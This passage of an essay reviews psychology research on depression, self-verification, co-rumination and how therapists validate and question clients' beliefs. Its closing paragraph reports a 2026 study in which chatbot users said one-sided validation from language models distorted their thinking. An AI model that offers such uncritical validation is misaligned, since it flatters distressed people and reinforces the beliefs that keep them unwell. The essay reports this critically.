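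Some of the 1992 results do look like balance. As Gregg points out, depressed students wanted friends and dating partners to see them less favourably than other students wanted to be seen, but they never wanted to be seen unfavourably. When researchers asked how much they wanted to meet each of two evaluators, their answers were seldom below moderate for either.

Alloy and Lipman also doubted that depressed people want any feedback, since depression makes people apathetic. If depressed people don't care which evaluator they meet, their choices are weak evidence of what they want.

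Jill Hooley and John Richters made a different objection. Many students who score high on a depression questionnaire would not meet the clinical criteria for depression, and people who do meet them might behave differently. Someone in severe distress has more reason to want relief, so she might seek praise when a mildly unhappy student would be curious about her faults.

Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi replied in the same year with two more studies. The first let people take part in an unrelated experiment instead of meeting either evaluator. Mildly depressed people preferred the unfavourable evaluator to the other experiment, and the other experiment to the favourable evaluator. Indifference can't explain the second preference, because people who don't care what others think of them have no reason to avoid a favourable evaluator.

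In the second study, mildly depressed people asked more about their weaknesses after receiving praise than after receiving criticism. Swann reads this as an effort to restore a self-view that the praise had disturbed. But people who only wanted a balanced picture might also ask about their faults after hearing about their virtues. So the result is stronger evidence against the idea that they were indifferent to the feedback than against the idea that they wanted balance.

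The 1996 experiment answers most of the other objections. Depressed participants rated their general wish for feedback about themselves at 6.85 on a 9-point scale, close to the high self-esteem group's 7.05 and above the low self-esteem group's 5.75, so they were not apathetic. If they had sought favourable and unfavourable feedback evenly, about half would have chosen the unfavourable profile, but 82% did. They also preferred it more strongly (by 1.93 points) than the high self-esteem group preferred the favourable one (by 1.00).

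It also goes against Hooley and Richters's guess about severity. Giesler and colleagues re-sorted everyone by questionnaire score alone, using the lower cut-off common in earlier research, and 78% of the 41 people who then counted as depressed had chosen the unfavourable profile. Their figures imply that this was true of 23 of the 28 with a diagnosis and 9 of the 13 without, so the milder cases were, if anything, less drawn to criticism. Hooley and Richters were right to distrust the quick methods, though, because nine people who had seemed depressed on a questionnaire or over the phone did not meet the criteria, and the researchers left them out.

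The balance explanation could still hold if being balanced means judging fairly which summary is more accurate. A depressed person would then pick the summary with the words "unhappy" and "unconfident" because it seemed more accurate, without wanting confirmation. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to offer depressed people criticism that they find no more accurate than the praise. The low self-esteem group was in roughly that position, and it showed no clear preference.

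The experimenters also could not assign people to be depressed. Depressed people differ from others in many ways, and the study had no comparison group with a different disorder, so Giesler and colleagues concede that anxiety, for example, might have contributed to the results. They reply that the people with low self-esteem who found the unfavourable summary more accurate also chose it, and these people were probably not especially anxious.

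### How room-mates and partners respond

Researchers have mostly studied the next step, rejection, in student room-mates, who can't easily get away from each other before the end of term. In a 1992 study by Joiner, Alfano and Metalsky, the depressed students whose room-mates rejected them most were men who also had low self-esteem and kept asking for reassurance. Also that year, Swann and colleagues found that when mildly depressed students wanted criticism from their room-mates in the middle of a semester, the room-mates were more likely to dislike them at the end.

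Joiner and Metalsky then tested the combined account in *A prospective test of an integrative interpersonal theory of depression* (1995). They measured students' depression, reassurance seeking and negative feedback seeking, and asked the students' room-mates what they thought of them at the start and three weeks later. Room-mates came to think less of men who showed all three. This did not happen to women, or to men who were anxious instead of depressed.

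This fits Joiner's idea that people find requests for both comfort and criticism particularly hard to live with. But a result that appears only when three conditions are met at once, and only in one sex, usually rests on a small number of people. The theory also gives no reason why women who make both requests should escape rejection.

The pooled evidence is broader but concerns simpler relationships. Starr and Davila (2008), in *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection*, combined the studies of reassurance seeking. Wakeling, Stukas and colleagues (2020), in *Negative Feedback Seeking and Excessive Reassurance Seeking Behavior and Depression*, later pooled 134 results from 102 studies and included the search for criticism. For each correlation, the last column shows what share of people above average on the first measure would also be above average on the second,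 if scores followed bell curves. With no relationship, the share would be 50%.

| | Results pooled | Correlation | Above average on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance seeking and depression (2008) | 38 | .32 | 60% |
| Reassurance seeking and depression (2020) | 103 | .33 | 61% |
| Negative feedback seeking and depression (2020) | 31 | .26 | 58% |
| Reassurance seeking and rejection (2008) | 16 | .14 | 54% |

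Depressed people tend to ask for both comfort and criticism, but the link between asking and being rejected, on which Coyne's theory depends, is weak. It was also stronger when the person seeking reassurance reported the rejection than when someone else reported it. A depressed person may feel rejected by a friend whose opinion of her hasn't changed, which would produce part of the correlation even if no friend was irritated. Stewart and Harkness (2015) wrote that nobody had yet tested the theory against an objective sign of rejection, such as a partner ending the relationship.

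Starr and Davila found a stronger link between reassurance seeking and depression in samples with more women, while Wakeling and colleagues found no difference by gender or symptom severity. Wakeling and colleagues found that the link was weaker in long romantic relationships, and that negative feedback seeking was less closely tied to depression in romantic relationships than in others. They suggest that close, lasting relationships protect people.

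That last result fits poorly with Swann's account of marriage, which predicts that people feel freer to seek criticism from a committed partner than from an acquaintance. He could answer that people have less need to ask for criticism when their spouse already shares their view of themselves.

In *Interpersonal Experiences in Clinical Depression*, Stefanovich (2013) studied 31 clinical participants and found that those with more symptoms sought more reassurance but not more criticism. But with 31 people, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of .26 would usually go undetected.

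### Which steps have causal evidence

Most of these figures come from questionnaires that people filled in at a single sitting, so they can't show whether asking for reassurance makes others pull away. People could as easily ask for reassurance because others are pulling away, since a student whose room-mate has started to avoid her has good reason to ask whether he still likes her.

The room-mate studies are better evidence because they measured the behaviour first and the rejection later, but they don't rule out a third cause. A student who is often irritable, for example, might both ask for reassurance and annoy his room-mate, who might not mind the questions at all.

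True experiments have tested whether depressed behaviour causes rejection. Giesler and colleagues cite several in which an actor played a depressed person, and the people who talked to him rejected him much as they would reject someone who was really depressed. The behaviour must have caused the rejection, because the actor was not depressed. But depressed behaviour includes a flat voice, little eye contact, complaints about oneself and confiding too much too soon. If an actor does all of these, the experiment shows that the combination puts people off, but not that requests for reassurance do.

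Jennissen and colleagues looked for others' reactions in their movements, which are harder to fake than answers on a form. They filmed 88 depressed patients and 26 healthy people as trained interviewers asked them general questions, such as how they would describe themselves. Software then measured how often one person's movements followed the other's within five seconds. The more depressed the patients were, the less often the interviewers followed their movements, but patients followed the interviewers about as often whatever their symptoms. The interviewers may have been starting to withdraw, or the more depressed patients may have given them less to follow. Jennissen and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since they describe the patients as taking less initiative.

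For the theory to hold, rejection must also make the depression worse. Haeffel, Voelz and Joiner (2007) describe two lines of research on reassurance seeking, one on whether it affects how closely depression goes with a lack of support and the other on whether it makes people more likely to become depressed under stress. On the second question, Joiner and Metalsky reported six studies in *Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, one of which followed people who had no symptoms at the start, and concluded that reassurance seeking is a risk factor for later depression. In their account the behaviour comes before the illness, whereas Coyne had started from someone already in distress.

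Studies of teenagers give mixed support to the loop. According to Kristensen and colleagues, two teams found that depressive symptoms predicted later loneliness but not the reverse, while a third, which followed teenagers for five years, found that each predicted the other. Kristensen and colleagues object that all three studies mixed up differences between people with changes within a person. Lonely teenagers may be more depressed than other teenagers year after year without either condition causing the other. To test Coyne's theory, researchers need to check whether people become more isolated than usual after being more depressed than usual.

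### Choosing sad music

Other researchers have asked whether depressed people hold on to their sadness as well as their low opinion of themselves. *Sad as a Matter of Evidence* (Arens and Stangier, 2020) compared 50 patients with major depression at a clinic in Frankfurt with 50 people who had never had a mood disorder. Everyone heard 30-second excerpts from six instrumental pieces, two sad, two happy and two neutral, and picked one to hear in full later. The sad pieces included Samuel Barber's *Adagio for Strings*.

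| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose sad music | 51% | 32% |
| Chose neutral music | 16% | 18% |
| Chose happy music | 33% | 50% |

The two groups reacted alike to the music, so the patients were not picking sad pieces because they found them less sad. Current mood explained only part of the difference in what the groups chose.

Participants also rated how much they chose the music because it made them feel good and because it made them feel like themselves. Among those who chose sad music, the depressed patients leaned towards feeling like themselves and the others towards feeling good. Arens and Stangier conclude that depressed people pursue sadness because it fits their sense of who they are.

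The same patients had almost no wish to be sad in daily life. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much they wanted to feel sad at 1.4, against 1.1 for the other group, and how much they wanted to feel happy at 4.1, against 4.2. Someone can choose sad music because it suits her and still very much want to stop being depressed. In an earlier study of depressed young women, most of those who preferred sad music said that it calmed them. The Frankfurt patients likewise agreed slightly more that sadness can feel good or relaxing than that it confirms who they are (3.3 against 3.1).

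The comparison is also correlational, like the one between Giesler's groups, and people answered only one question about each motive, after they had chosen. Music also has no opinion of the listener, so it can't confirm a self-view as another person can, and "it made me feel like myself" may mean only that the music matched how the patient felt.

A more direct test is to tell people what depression is like and see whether depressed people conform to the description. In *Depression and the Adoption of Faux Depression Symptoms* (2021), researchers falsely told some people that colours fade for depressed people and others that colours grow stronger, then had them gaze at colours. People with more depressive symptoms tended to see whichever change they had heard was typical of depression. In *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect*, Hart, Cease and Lambert (2023) followed this with two preregistered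 studies of 665 people in total, and report that more depressed people also remembered their experience of such a task in a way that made them seem more depressed.

Because the researchers decided what to tell each person, the description caused the differences in what people reported. It is less certain that they wanted to seem depressed. A woman who knows she is depressed and believes that depressed people see colours fade has a reason to expect fading, and may think she sees it. She might report a symptom she dreaded just as readily.

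## Friends who dwell on distress together

In Coyne's theory, the people around a depressed woman tire of her and pull away. But some friends stay up with her until two in the morning, going over what her boyfriend meant by his message and how awful she feels, and do the same the next evening. She and her friends don't reject each other, and they may feel closer as a result.

The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination in 2002 for repeated, problem-focused talk between two people that dwells on negative feelings.

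### Confiding, brooding and doing both together

Telling a friend that you failed an exam is ordinary disclosure. It becomes co-rumination when the two of you keep returning to the exam after you both know all the facts, speculating about why you failed and what will go wrong next. Unlike a person ruminating alone, each friend can prompt the other to go on.

Talking about problems isn't harmful in itself. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* lists what friends can offer in such conversations, including advice, help with coping and the reassurance of not being alone.

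Rose measured co-rumination with a questionnaire about how a person and their closest friend talk. It covers how often the pair discuss problems instead of doing something else, how much each encourages the other to continue, and how much they dwell on bad feelings. The problems can be of any kind, so a girl can score high by talking about her parents' divorce, which has nothing to do with her own worth. But if she says that her boyfriend left because she is boring, and her friend helps her look for more signs that she is, the friend is confirming a negative self-view. The questionnaire doesn't measure whether this happens, so research on co-rumination bears only indirectly on Swann's theory.

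### Closer friendships and more symptoms

Rose gave the questionnaire to 608 children in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades. Those who co-ruminated more had closer and better friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys, which helped explain both their better friendships and their greater distress.

Calmes and Roberts (2008), in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships*, studied the same question in college students. They note that in Rose's data, co-rumination's overlap with solitary rumination explained the distress, while its overlap with disclosure explained the satisfaction with the friendship. If that is right, friends could benefit from confiding in each other without the distress of repeatedly going over their problems.

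But Rose had questioned the children only once, so she could not tell whether co-rumination led to symptoms or unhappy children had more to talk about. In a 2007 study, Rose, Carlson and Waller questioned 813 children in the same four grades twice, six months apart. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start had larger gains in friendship quality and larger increases in symptoms. Among boys, co-rumination predicted better friendships but not more symptoms. Girls who began with more symptoms or closer friendships also came to co-ruminate more, so the effects seem to run in both directions. The other person in Coyne's loop eventually loses patience, but closer friendship gives these friends a reason to continue.

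Co-rumination may harm the friend too. *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* followed 274 pairs of same-sex friends for six months and found that depressive symptoms spread from one friend to the other. Co-rumination helped to explain the spread, but ordinary disclosure did not, which again suggests that confiding is not harmful in itself. Friends often face the same troubles, though, and a bully at school who torments both of them would give them similar symptoms and plenty to talk about.

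In *Co-rumination predicts the onset of depressive disorders*, researchers followed adolescents for two years and found that those who co-ruminated more at the start developed clinically significant depression sooner. *Clarifying co-rumination*, a study of 83 girls, found that co-rumination was associated with depressive symptoms but did not predict changes in them. With so few girls, the study could easily have missed a weak effect.

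### What the pooled studies leave standing

The effect is probably weak. Spendelow and colleagues (2017) pooled 38 studies of 12,829 young people and found correlations of .14 to .26 between co-rumination and measures of depression, anxiety and similar problems. Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 66 studies of 27,794 people and found a correlation of .13 with depressive symptoms. That is about as weak as the link between reassurance seeking and rejection.

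Dwelling on distress with friends is linked much more strongly to good relationships than to emotional problems. *A meta-analysis on Co-Rumination* (Lai, Ren and Tao, 2018) found that co-rumination correlated .42 with relationship quality and .15 with emotional problems. The correlation with emotional problems fell to .08 after controlling for how much people ruminate alone, so solitary rumination accounts for some of the apparent harm.

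Spendelow and colleagues used only data collected at a single time, so they can't show whether co-rumination comes before the symptoms. The individual studies that took earlier symptoms into account disagree. Rose's group found a rise in symptoms among girls, but the study of 83 girls found no change.

*More benefits than costs* (2026) separated differences between people from changes within a person, which Kristensen and colleagues had found missing from studies of loneliness. Adolescents who generally co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms and better friendships. But when an adolescent co-ruminated more than usual, their friendship was better than usual and their depressive symptoms were no worse. Co-rumination also predicted no later change in either. The adolescents who co-ruminate most may already have been prone to depression. These results weaken the case that co-rumination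 is harmful but don't rule it out, because the analysis can miss harm that takes longer to build up than the gap between questionnaires.

It is well established that girls and women co-ruminate more than boys and men. Lai and colleagues put the difference at 0.75 standard deviations in adolescents and 0.32 in adults. Whether co-rumination also harms girls more is doubtful, because neither Spendelow and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues found that its link with symptoms depended on gender. However, Rose's group had found the gender difference in whether symptoms rose over six months, which is a slightly different question.

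*Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* reports that support was associated with rising symptoms in pairs of friends who already had relatively many. Co-rumination is one possible reason, though the study did not measure it. Van der Mey-Baijens, Vuijk and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, and report that a best friend's support made stress worse when co-rumination was very high. The adolescents chose their own friends, however, so very stressed ones may also have sought out more support.

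### Telling the listener how to respond

Experimenters can hardly assign people friendships, but they can tell a friend what to say during a ten-minute conversation. Nils and Rimé (2012) did this in *Beyond the Myth of Venting* to test the popular belief that talking about an upsetting experience relieves the distress. Earlier studies had given this belief little support. People who had talked about an emotional event were no less affected by it later than people who had kept such an event secret, although those who talked tended to say it had helped. Nils and Rimé argue that this is because people who retell an event without changing how they interpret it feel the same emotion again.

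Nils and Rimé had 89 psychology students each bring someone close to them, usually a friend. The guest watched a distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes. The researchers had told some students to be warm and understanding and others to stay emotionally neutral. They had also told half of each group to offer a more hopeful reading of the film, such as that these pictures had helped tighten the laws on sex tourism and close the cattle markets. Two days later the guests watched the film again.

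| How the listener responded | Upset after the talk (1 to 10) | Upset two days later (1 to 10) | Closeness after the talk (1 to 7) | Felt benefit of the talk (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Empathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Reframing left people less upset both immediately and two days later, when the gap was about 1.4 points. Empathy made them more upset at first, but it also made them feel closer to the listener and less lonely. All three effects of empathy were gone by the second session.

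The last column shows how helpful the guests rated the conversation two days later. Guests with an empathic listener rated it as more helpful than the others did, though chance would produce a difference that large about 9 times in 100. Reframing had reduced the guests' distress but made no reliable difference to these ratings, so they seem to have been poor judges of what had helped them.

Nils and Rimé report that Lepore and colleagues found something similar in 2004. After watching an upsetting film, people who talked to a listener who questioned how they saw it recovered better than people who didn't talk, but talking to a listener who agreed with them made no difference.

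This result does not count against sympathy, because the reframing came with an acknowledgement of the guest's feelings. Nils and Rimé told every student who offered a reframing, even those otherwise meant to stay detached, to insist also that the guest's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate". The students who were only empathic were not allowed to give any opinion about the film. The reframing also consisted largely of facts, and a friend who says that everything happens for a reason offers nothing comparable.

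The film was also not about the viewer. Someone can accept that cattle markets have closed without changing her mind about herself, but it is harder to persuade her that a failed job interview doesn't prove she is worthless.

### What people with low self-esteem prefer

Denise Marigold, whose earlier experiment had helped people with low self-esteem enjoy a partner's compliment, studied this harder case with three colleagues. *You Can't Always Give What You Want* (2014) compared two ways of supporting someone after a bad experience. One was recasting the experience positively, with optimism and encouragement. The other, which they called negative validation, was acknowledging that the person's feelings were normal and appropriate to the situation.

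People with low self-esteem were less receptive to positive recasting than people with high self-esteem, but just as receptive to having their feelings acknowledged. Marigold attributes this to self-verification.

Her results don't require that explanation. "Anyone would be upset by that" acknowledges a feeling without agreeing that the person is a failure. If anything, it goes slightly against that belief, because it attributes her distress to the situation. Gregg could say she turns down the encouragement because she can't believe it, and accepts the sympathy because she can do so without believing anything new.

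Together with the film experiment, the finding suggests that the support these people prefer may not be the kind that helps them recover. Suppose Nadia, who thinks she is bad at her job, loses her place during a presentation, and her manager walks out before the end. She rings her friend Ruth and says she is useless and now everybody knows it.

In one version of the call, Ruth says, "That's horrible. Anyone would be upset after that." Nadia says she wanted the floor to open. "Of course you did," Ruth says, and tells her to have a bath and an early night. Nadia hangs up feeling understood, but still sure that the manager left because of her.

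In the other version, Ruth asks what time he left. Nadia says about ten to four, then remembers he had a train to catch. "So he'd have gone whatever you were saying," Ruth says. Nadia replies that she still lost her place, and that Ruth wasn't there. Nadia is rather annoyed when she hangs up, but she spends less of the evening thinking about the manager.

If asked that night which call she would rather have had, she would probably choose the first. That call could also turn into co-rumination if they went on to spend an hour discussing the manager's expression and what it might mean for her next pay review.

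Ruth could do both by saying that anyone would be upset and then asking about the train. In the film experiment, guests who got both felt about as close to their listeners as guests who got empathy alone (6.43 against 6.50), and were about a point less upset. Nils and Rimé suggest that the order matters, because people who have just had a shock want comfort and aren't ready to see things differently until later. They did not test this or measure their guests' self-esteem, so we can only guess whether the combination would work for Nadia.

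Marigold's experiments can't settle it either, since they mostly measured how people reacted to support at the time. They also tested encouragement more than new information. Ruth's question about the train gives Nadia a fact she can check against her own memory, which may be easier to accept than being told things will get better.

Ruth's own comfort also matters. Some of Marigold's participants said supporting a friend with low self-esteem was frustrating and tiring, and those who tried to put things in a positive light tended to think the conversation had gone badly. A friend who is guided by how well each call seems to go may learn to stop mentioning the train.

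## Acknowledging and challenging a client's beliefs in psychotherapy

If Nadia gets annoyed when Ruth mentions the train, Ruth can drop the subject, but a therapist has to return to it eventually, because Nadia has come to therapy to stop believing that she is useless. If Swann is right, she will also try to protect that belief.

Suppose Nadia's therapist thinks she is capable and tells her so every week. Nadia may decide that the therapist is easily impressed, or argue with each compliment and go home as sure of her uselessness as before. Swann adds that people become anxious when feedback clashes with their self-view and they can't easily dismiss it. He compares the extreme case to what the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut called disintegration anxiety, a sense of emptiness and disorientation. He also says people may withdraw from whoever gives the feedback, citing research on married couples.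 Clients might well withdraw too, since leaving a therapist is much easier than leaving a spouse, but he cites no study of clients who left for this reason.

Clients can also lose their progress at home. Swann imagines a woman who learns in therapy to take pride in her strengths and then returns each evening to a husband who despises her. If she begins to think better of herself, he may press her to go back to her old self or give up therapy.

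Swann thinks therapists have one advantage over spouses. A husband may feel that his wife's faults reflect on him and reject her for them, whereas a therapist can agree that a client has faults and still accept her.

He also suggests using the client's resistance. In 1988 he and two colleagues asked staunch conservatives questions that were too conservative even for them, such as why men always make better bosses than women. The conservatives objected, and their own attitudes then became somewhat more liberal. Some therapists similarly call an unassertive client a complete doormat in the hope that she will protest. But the therapist has to describe the client in more extreme terms than the client would. A man who already says "I'm a complete failure in every way" might simply agree with the therapist, who can't say anything more extreme.

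### Testing "I am a failure"

In cognitive therapy, now usually part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the client and therapist treat a belief such as "I am a failure" as a claim they can check together. The therapist asks questions that help the client examine the evidence and reach their own conclusion, a method called Socratic questioning.

*Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (Padesky, 2019) describes Stuart, a depressed client who called himself a complete failure. One therapist tried to change his mind by reminding him of his successes. Another helped him work out how he would like things to be, and he agreed to try talking to his children more, laughing more and encouraging them. Padesky, a psychologist, prefers the second approach because she thinks Socratic questioning should help clients discover things, not change their minds for them. She divides Socratic questioning into four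 stages: asking for information, listening with empathy, summarising, and asking what the summary means for the belief.

*Rethinking How We Teach Socratic Questioning* (Waltman, 2020) has a similar list but begins with choosing which belief to question. A patient in PsyPost's *Socratic questioning* (2015) says that he is a total failure and that life isn't worth living because his marriage ended in divorce. The therapist should first find out whether he is thinking of suicide, and then question the belief "I'm a total failure" rather than the divorce, which is a fact.

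The therapist then tries to understand how the man came to believe it. Perhaps nobody else in his family has ever divorced, and his father used to sneer at people who did. Waltman holds that people "come by their beliefs honestly", and he finds them more open to alternatives once they feel listened to.

The therapist waits until then to ask what he might be missing. Is everyone who gets divorced a failure? Does he know any divorced people who aren't? What has he succeeded at? Waltman distinguishes what clients fail to notice from what they have never found out because they avoid it. This man may overlook that his daughter rings him every Sunday, and he may not know whether his old friends would be glad to hear from him because he has stopped calling them.

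The therapist writes down what they have found, in the man's own words. Padesky insists on this because if a client says he had a "tough" week and the therapist calls it "challenging", he has to stop and work out what the therapist meant. Finally, the therapist asks how the notes fit with the man's original belief.

Waltman warns against ending with a purely positive thought, which won't last if it doesn't fit the client's life. The client might stop believing "I'm a success" when the next letter arrives from his ex-wife's solicitor. "My marriage failed, and my daughter still wants to talk to me" is more likely to last because he can believe it. The client and therapist then agree on a way to test the new thought during the week, such as ringing one of the friends.

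All this takes longer than telling him he isn't a failure. But Waltman says that therapists who simply give clients the answer have to repeat it week after week because it doesn't sink in. The University of Washington's *CBT+ Draft Socratic Technique Handout* (2015) warns that trying to talk clients into a better thought can lead them to defend the old one. Defending it may help preserve it, since in Swann and Hill's experiment the people who got to dispute feedback were the ones whose self-views didn't change. When a client can't yet believe an alternative, the handout suggests asking whether she would feel better if she did. That separates believing something from wanting it to be true, much as Gregg does.

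### Does questioning reduce depression?

The main evidence comes from Justin Braun, Daniel Strunk and their colleagues at Ohio State University, who studied 55 depressed patients during 16 weeks of cognitive therapy. According to PsyPost, they used videos of each patient's first three sessions to estimate how much the therapist used Socratic questioning, and patients filled in a symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 63, before every session. When a therapist used one standard deviation more questioning than usual with a patient, that patient scored about 1.5 points lower at the next session. The link remained when the researchers accounted for the quality of the working relationship.

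An improvement of 1.5 points is small, though it could add up over several sessions. Because the researchers compared each patient only with themselves, the result can't be due to some patients being easier to treat than others. But the researchers didn't assign therapists to ask more questions in some sessions, so therapists may have asked more on days when a patient was already more willing to think things over.

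A later study by the same group, also of 55 patients, *Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning* (Vittorio, Braun and colleagues, 2021), found a stronger link between questioning and improvement in people with a pessimistic bias and in those not taking antidepressants. If people with the bleakest views were the most determined to protect them, questioning should have helped them least. *Using Socratic Questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction* (Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues) reports evidence that questioning reduces symptoms by changing what patients think. Padesky also cites a study in which improvement among people with post-traumatic stress disorder was related to their therapists' skill at questioning.

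However, *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a review, says there is little research on these methods, and none on whether patients are better off at the end of therapy.

Other treatments also change people's beliefs about themselves. A meta-analysis, *The effects of cognitive behavior therapy for adult depression on dysfunctional thinking*, found that CBT reliably reduced such negative thoughts, but no more than other psychotherapies or medication did. Medication doesn't involve questioning a patient's reasoning, so either there are several ways to change a belief or the beliefs fade as the depression lifts.

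*Symptom-specific effects of counselling for depression compared to cognitive–behavioural therapy* reports a more awkward result for cognitive therapists. Counselling for depression relies mostly on empathic listening and exploring feelings, yet counselling, not CBT, seemed to act directly on thoughts of being a failure. CBT seemed to act on worry and trouble relaxing. These results are a hint at most, because they changed a good deal depending on whether the researchers measured improvement from the first session or the second.

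### Validating only what is valid

The American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people who were repeatedly suicidal, many of whom had borderline personality disorder. She found that they took constant pressure to change as criticism, while sympathy alone left their problems unchanged. So the therapist accepts clients as they are and also pushes them to change, often in the same session.

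Linehan calls the accepting half validation, which means showing a client that her response makes sense. Linehan distinguishes six levels of validation. In the examples below, Nadia is telling a therapist about her presentation.

| Level | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | Listens without glancing at the clock |
| 2 | Reflects back without judgment | "You wanted the floor to open." |
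| 3 | Puts into words what she hasn't said | "I wonder if you were ashamed, too." |
| 4 | Explains the reaction by her past | "Your teachers laughed at your mistakes, so you expect it." |
| 5 | Explains it by the present situation | "Most people would be upset if their manager walked out." |
| 6 | Treats her as an equal, not as fragile | "Ouch. I'd have hated that. Could you ask him why he left?" |

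Linehan points out in *Levels of Validation* that the other levels depend on the first, since nobody can validate a person without paying attention. She also wants clients to learn validation and use it with other people.

Her rule is to validate only what is valid. Nadia's distress is valid, because losing your place in front of your manager is unpleasant, but her conclusion that he left because she is useless isn't valid if he had a train to catch. A response can also make sense in one way and not in another. If a woman's father used to hit her, it makes sense that she is frightened when her boss raises his voice, but that doesn't mean her boss is about to hit her. The therapist can tell her that her fear makes sense and leave open whether she is in danger.

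### Starting with what the client already believes

The psychologist Stephen Finn developed Therapeutic Assessment, which turns psychological testing into a short treatment. Clients say what they want to learn about themselves, take the tests, and discuss the results with the assessor.

Finn sorts assessment results by how well they fit the client's self-view. Level 1 information is what the client already believes, level 2 changes or extends it slightly, and level 3 conflicts with it. The assessor presents them in that order. With a student who thinks he is lazy, the assessor might first say that he gets very little done and is ashamed of it, then suggest that what he calls laziness looks more like depression. If the student has always thought of himself as easy-going, the assessor would wait until last to say that he is also very angry with his parents, and might leave it for another day.

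Starting with accurate criticism applies Swann's theory, because it shows that the assessor knows the client and so makes later, surprising feedback easier to believe. Markant's model of how people judge a source supports the same approach without assuming that people want their self-views confirmed.

Finn and Mary Tonsager tested the approach in 1992 with students waiting for therapy. They gave 32 students feedback on a long personality questionnaire and gave 28 others the same amount of attention without feedback. Two weeks later, the students who received feedback had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms, while the others had hardly changed. Some of the feedback was blunt. Swann quotes the phrase "depressed, thought disordered, angry, obsessional", and sums up what patients seemed to value as "you seem to know all my shortcomings but still like me".

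He offers two reasons why confirming a negative self-view might help. It shows people that they are at least competent at knowing themselves, and it makes them feel less alone because somebody has made the effort to understand them. Both reasons are plausible, but the trial can't test them because no participant received warm feedback that contradicted their self-view. The benefit may have come from being told anything personal by a friendly expert.

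Later trials of the method have been encouraging but haven't settled that point. In 2010 Poston and Hanson pooled 17 studies of assessment used as a treatment, including kinds of feedback other than Finn's, with 1,496 people in total. They found an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations. In 2014 De Saeger and colleagues gave 74 patients with severe personality problems, who were waiting for treatment, either Therapeutic Assessment or sessions about their goals. The assessment group expected more from treatment and was more satisfied, but its symptoms were no better.

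### Questioning and the working relationship

Therapists who fear that questioning will drive clients away have some reassuring evidence. Padesky describes a 2018 study in which lay people watched a ten-minute video of a therapist with a client who had panic disorder. The therapist either explained things or drew them out of the client with questions. Viewers thought the questioning session was more helpful and rated the therapist higher on empathy and on the working relationship. But the viewers were not being questioned themselves, and the study compared questioning with explanation. Comparing it with sympathy would have been a harder test.

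A small trial by Linehan's own group, published in 2002, points the other way. It compared dialectical behaviour therapy with a treatment that offered validation and twelve-step groups but didn't push for change, in 23 women with opioid dependence and borderline personality disorder. Everyone in the validation treatment stayed for the full year, compared with 64% in dialectical behaviour therapy. But in the last four months, the women in the validation treatment began using more opiates again, while those in dialectical behaviour therapy kept their gains. The trial was so small that the difference in who stayed amounts to four women. Still, the results are what one would expect if pressure to change drives some clients away but helps those who remain.

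A good relationship doesn't guarantee improvement either. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, a study of 98 depressed patients in CBT, found that the quality of the relationship in week five did not predict how much symptoms changed afterwards. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a review, found both positive and negative correlations between what therapists say and how patients fare. So a therapist shouldn't judge a session only by how warmly it ended.

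### Does acknowledging a feeling strengthen the belief?

Linehan's critics thought validation could do harm. According to The Carlat Report, a psychiatry publication, they objected to telling a suicidal patient that her suicidal thoughts made sense given what she had been through. They feared that this would reinforce the thoughts, and psychoanalysts warned that too much empathy would encourage such patients to see themselves as victims.

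Linehan rightly responds that explaining how a thought arose is different from agreeing with it, but a patient may not hear the difference. Swann's theory suggests that a patient with a negative self-view may be listening for confirmation of it, in which case "it makes sense that you think you're a failure" may sound like "you're a failure". "It makes sense that you're hurt" is safer because it concerns only the feeling. "You feel you're a failure" seems to acknowledge a feeling but repeats a belief, and if the therapist stops there, the belief goes unexamined.

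Experiments suggest that acknowledgement calms people. In 2011 Shenk and Fruzzetti gave students stressful arithmetic and either validated or dismissed their feelings. Those whose feelings were dismissed became more upset, and their hearts beat faster. The study didn't measure the students' beliefs, so it doesn't show how acknowledgement affects them. The film experiment by Nils and Rimé comes closer to testing this, and it found that empathy alone neither helped nor harmed people after two days. Acknowledging a feeling probably does little to strengthen or weaken a belief, and the risk is probably in never going on to challenge it.

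Practitioners disagree about when to move from acknowledging a belief to challenging it. Waltman wants to understand the belief before questioning it. Finn starts with what the client already thinks and moves outwards from there. In a 1993 conference paper, he, Swann and two colleagues reported that personality feedback has more impact when it differs mildly from people's self-views. Linehan sets no order and moves back and forth as the client needs. In Braun's study, the questioning that preceded improvement took place in the first three sessions, so a therapist needn't spend weeks on sympathy first. Beyond that, the order is a matter of clinical judgment, because the trials compared whole treatments rather than different orderings of the same steps.

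### Therapists and language models

Many people now take these beliefs to a chatbot instead. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 adults in the United States for six months, all of whom already used language models for emotional support at least once a week. Participants valued having a listener that was available at any hour and didn't judge them. One went to the chatbot because friends "get fatigued" by constant complaining. But participants also complained that one-sided validation distorted their thinking. Vecchione and colleagues argue that a general-purpose chatbot has no professional duty to challenge patterns that keep a person distressed, as a therapist does.

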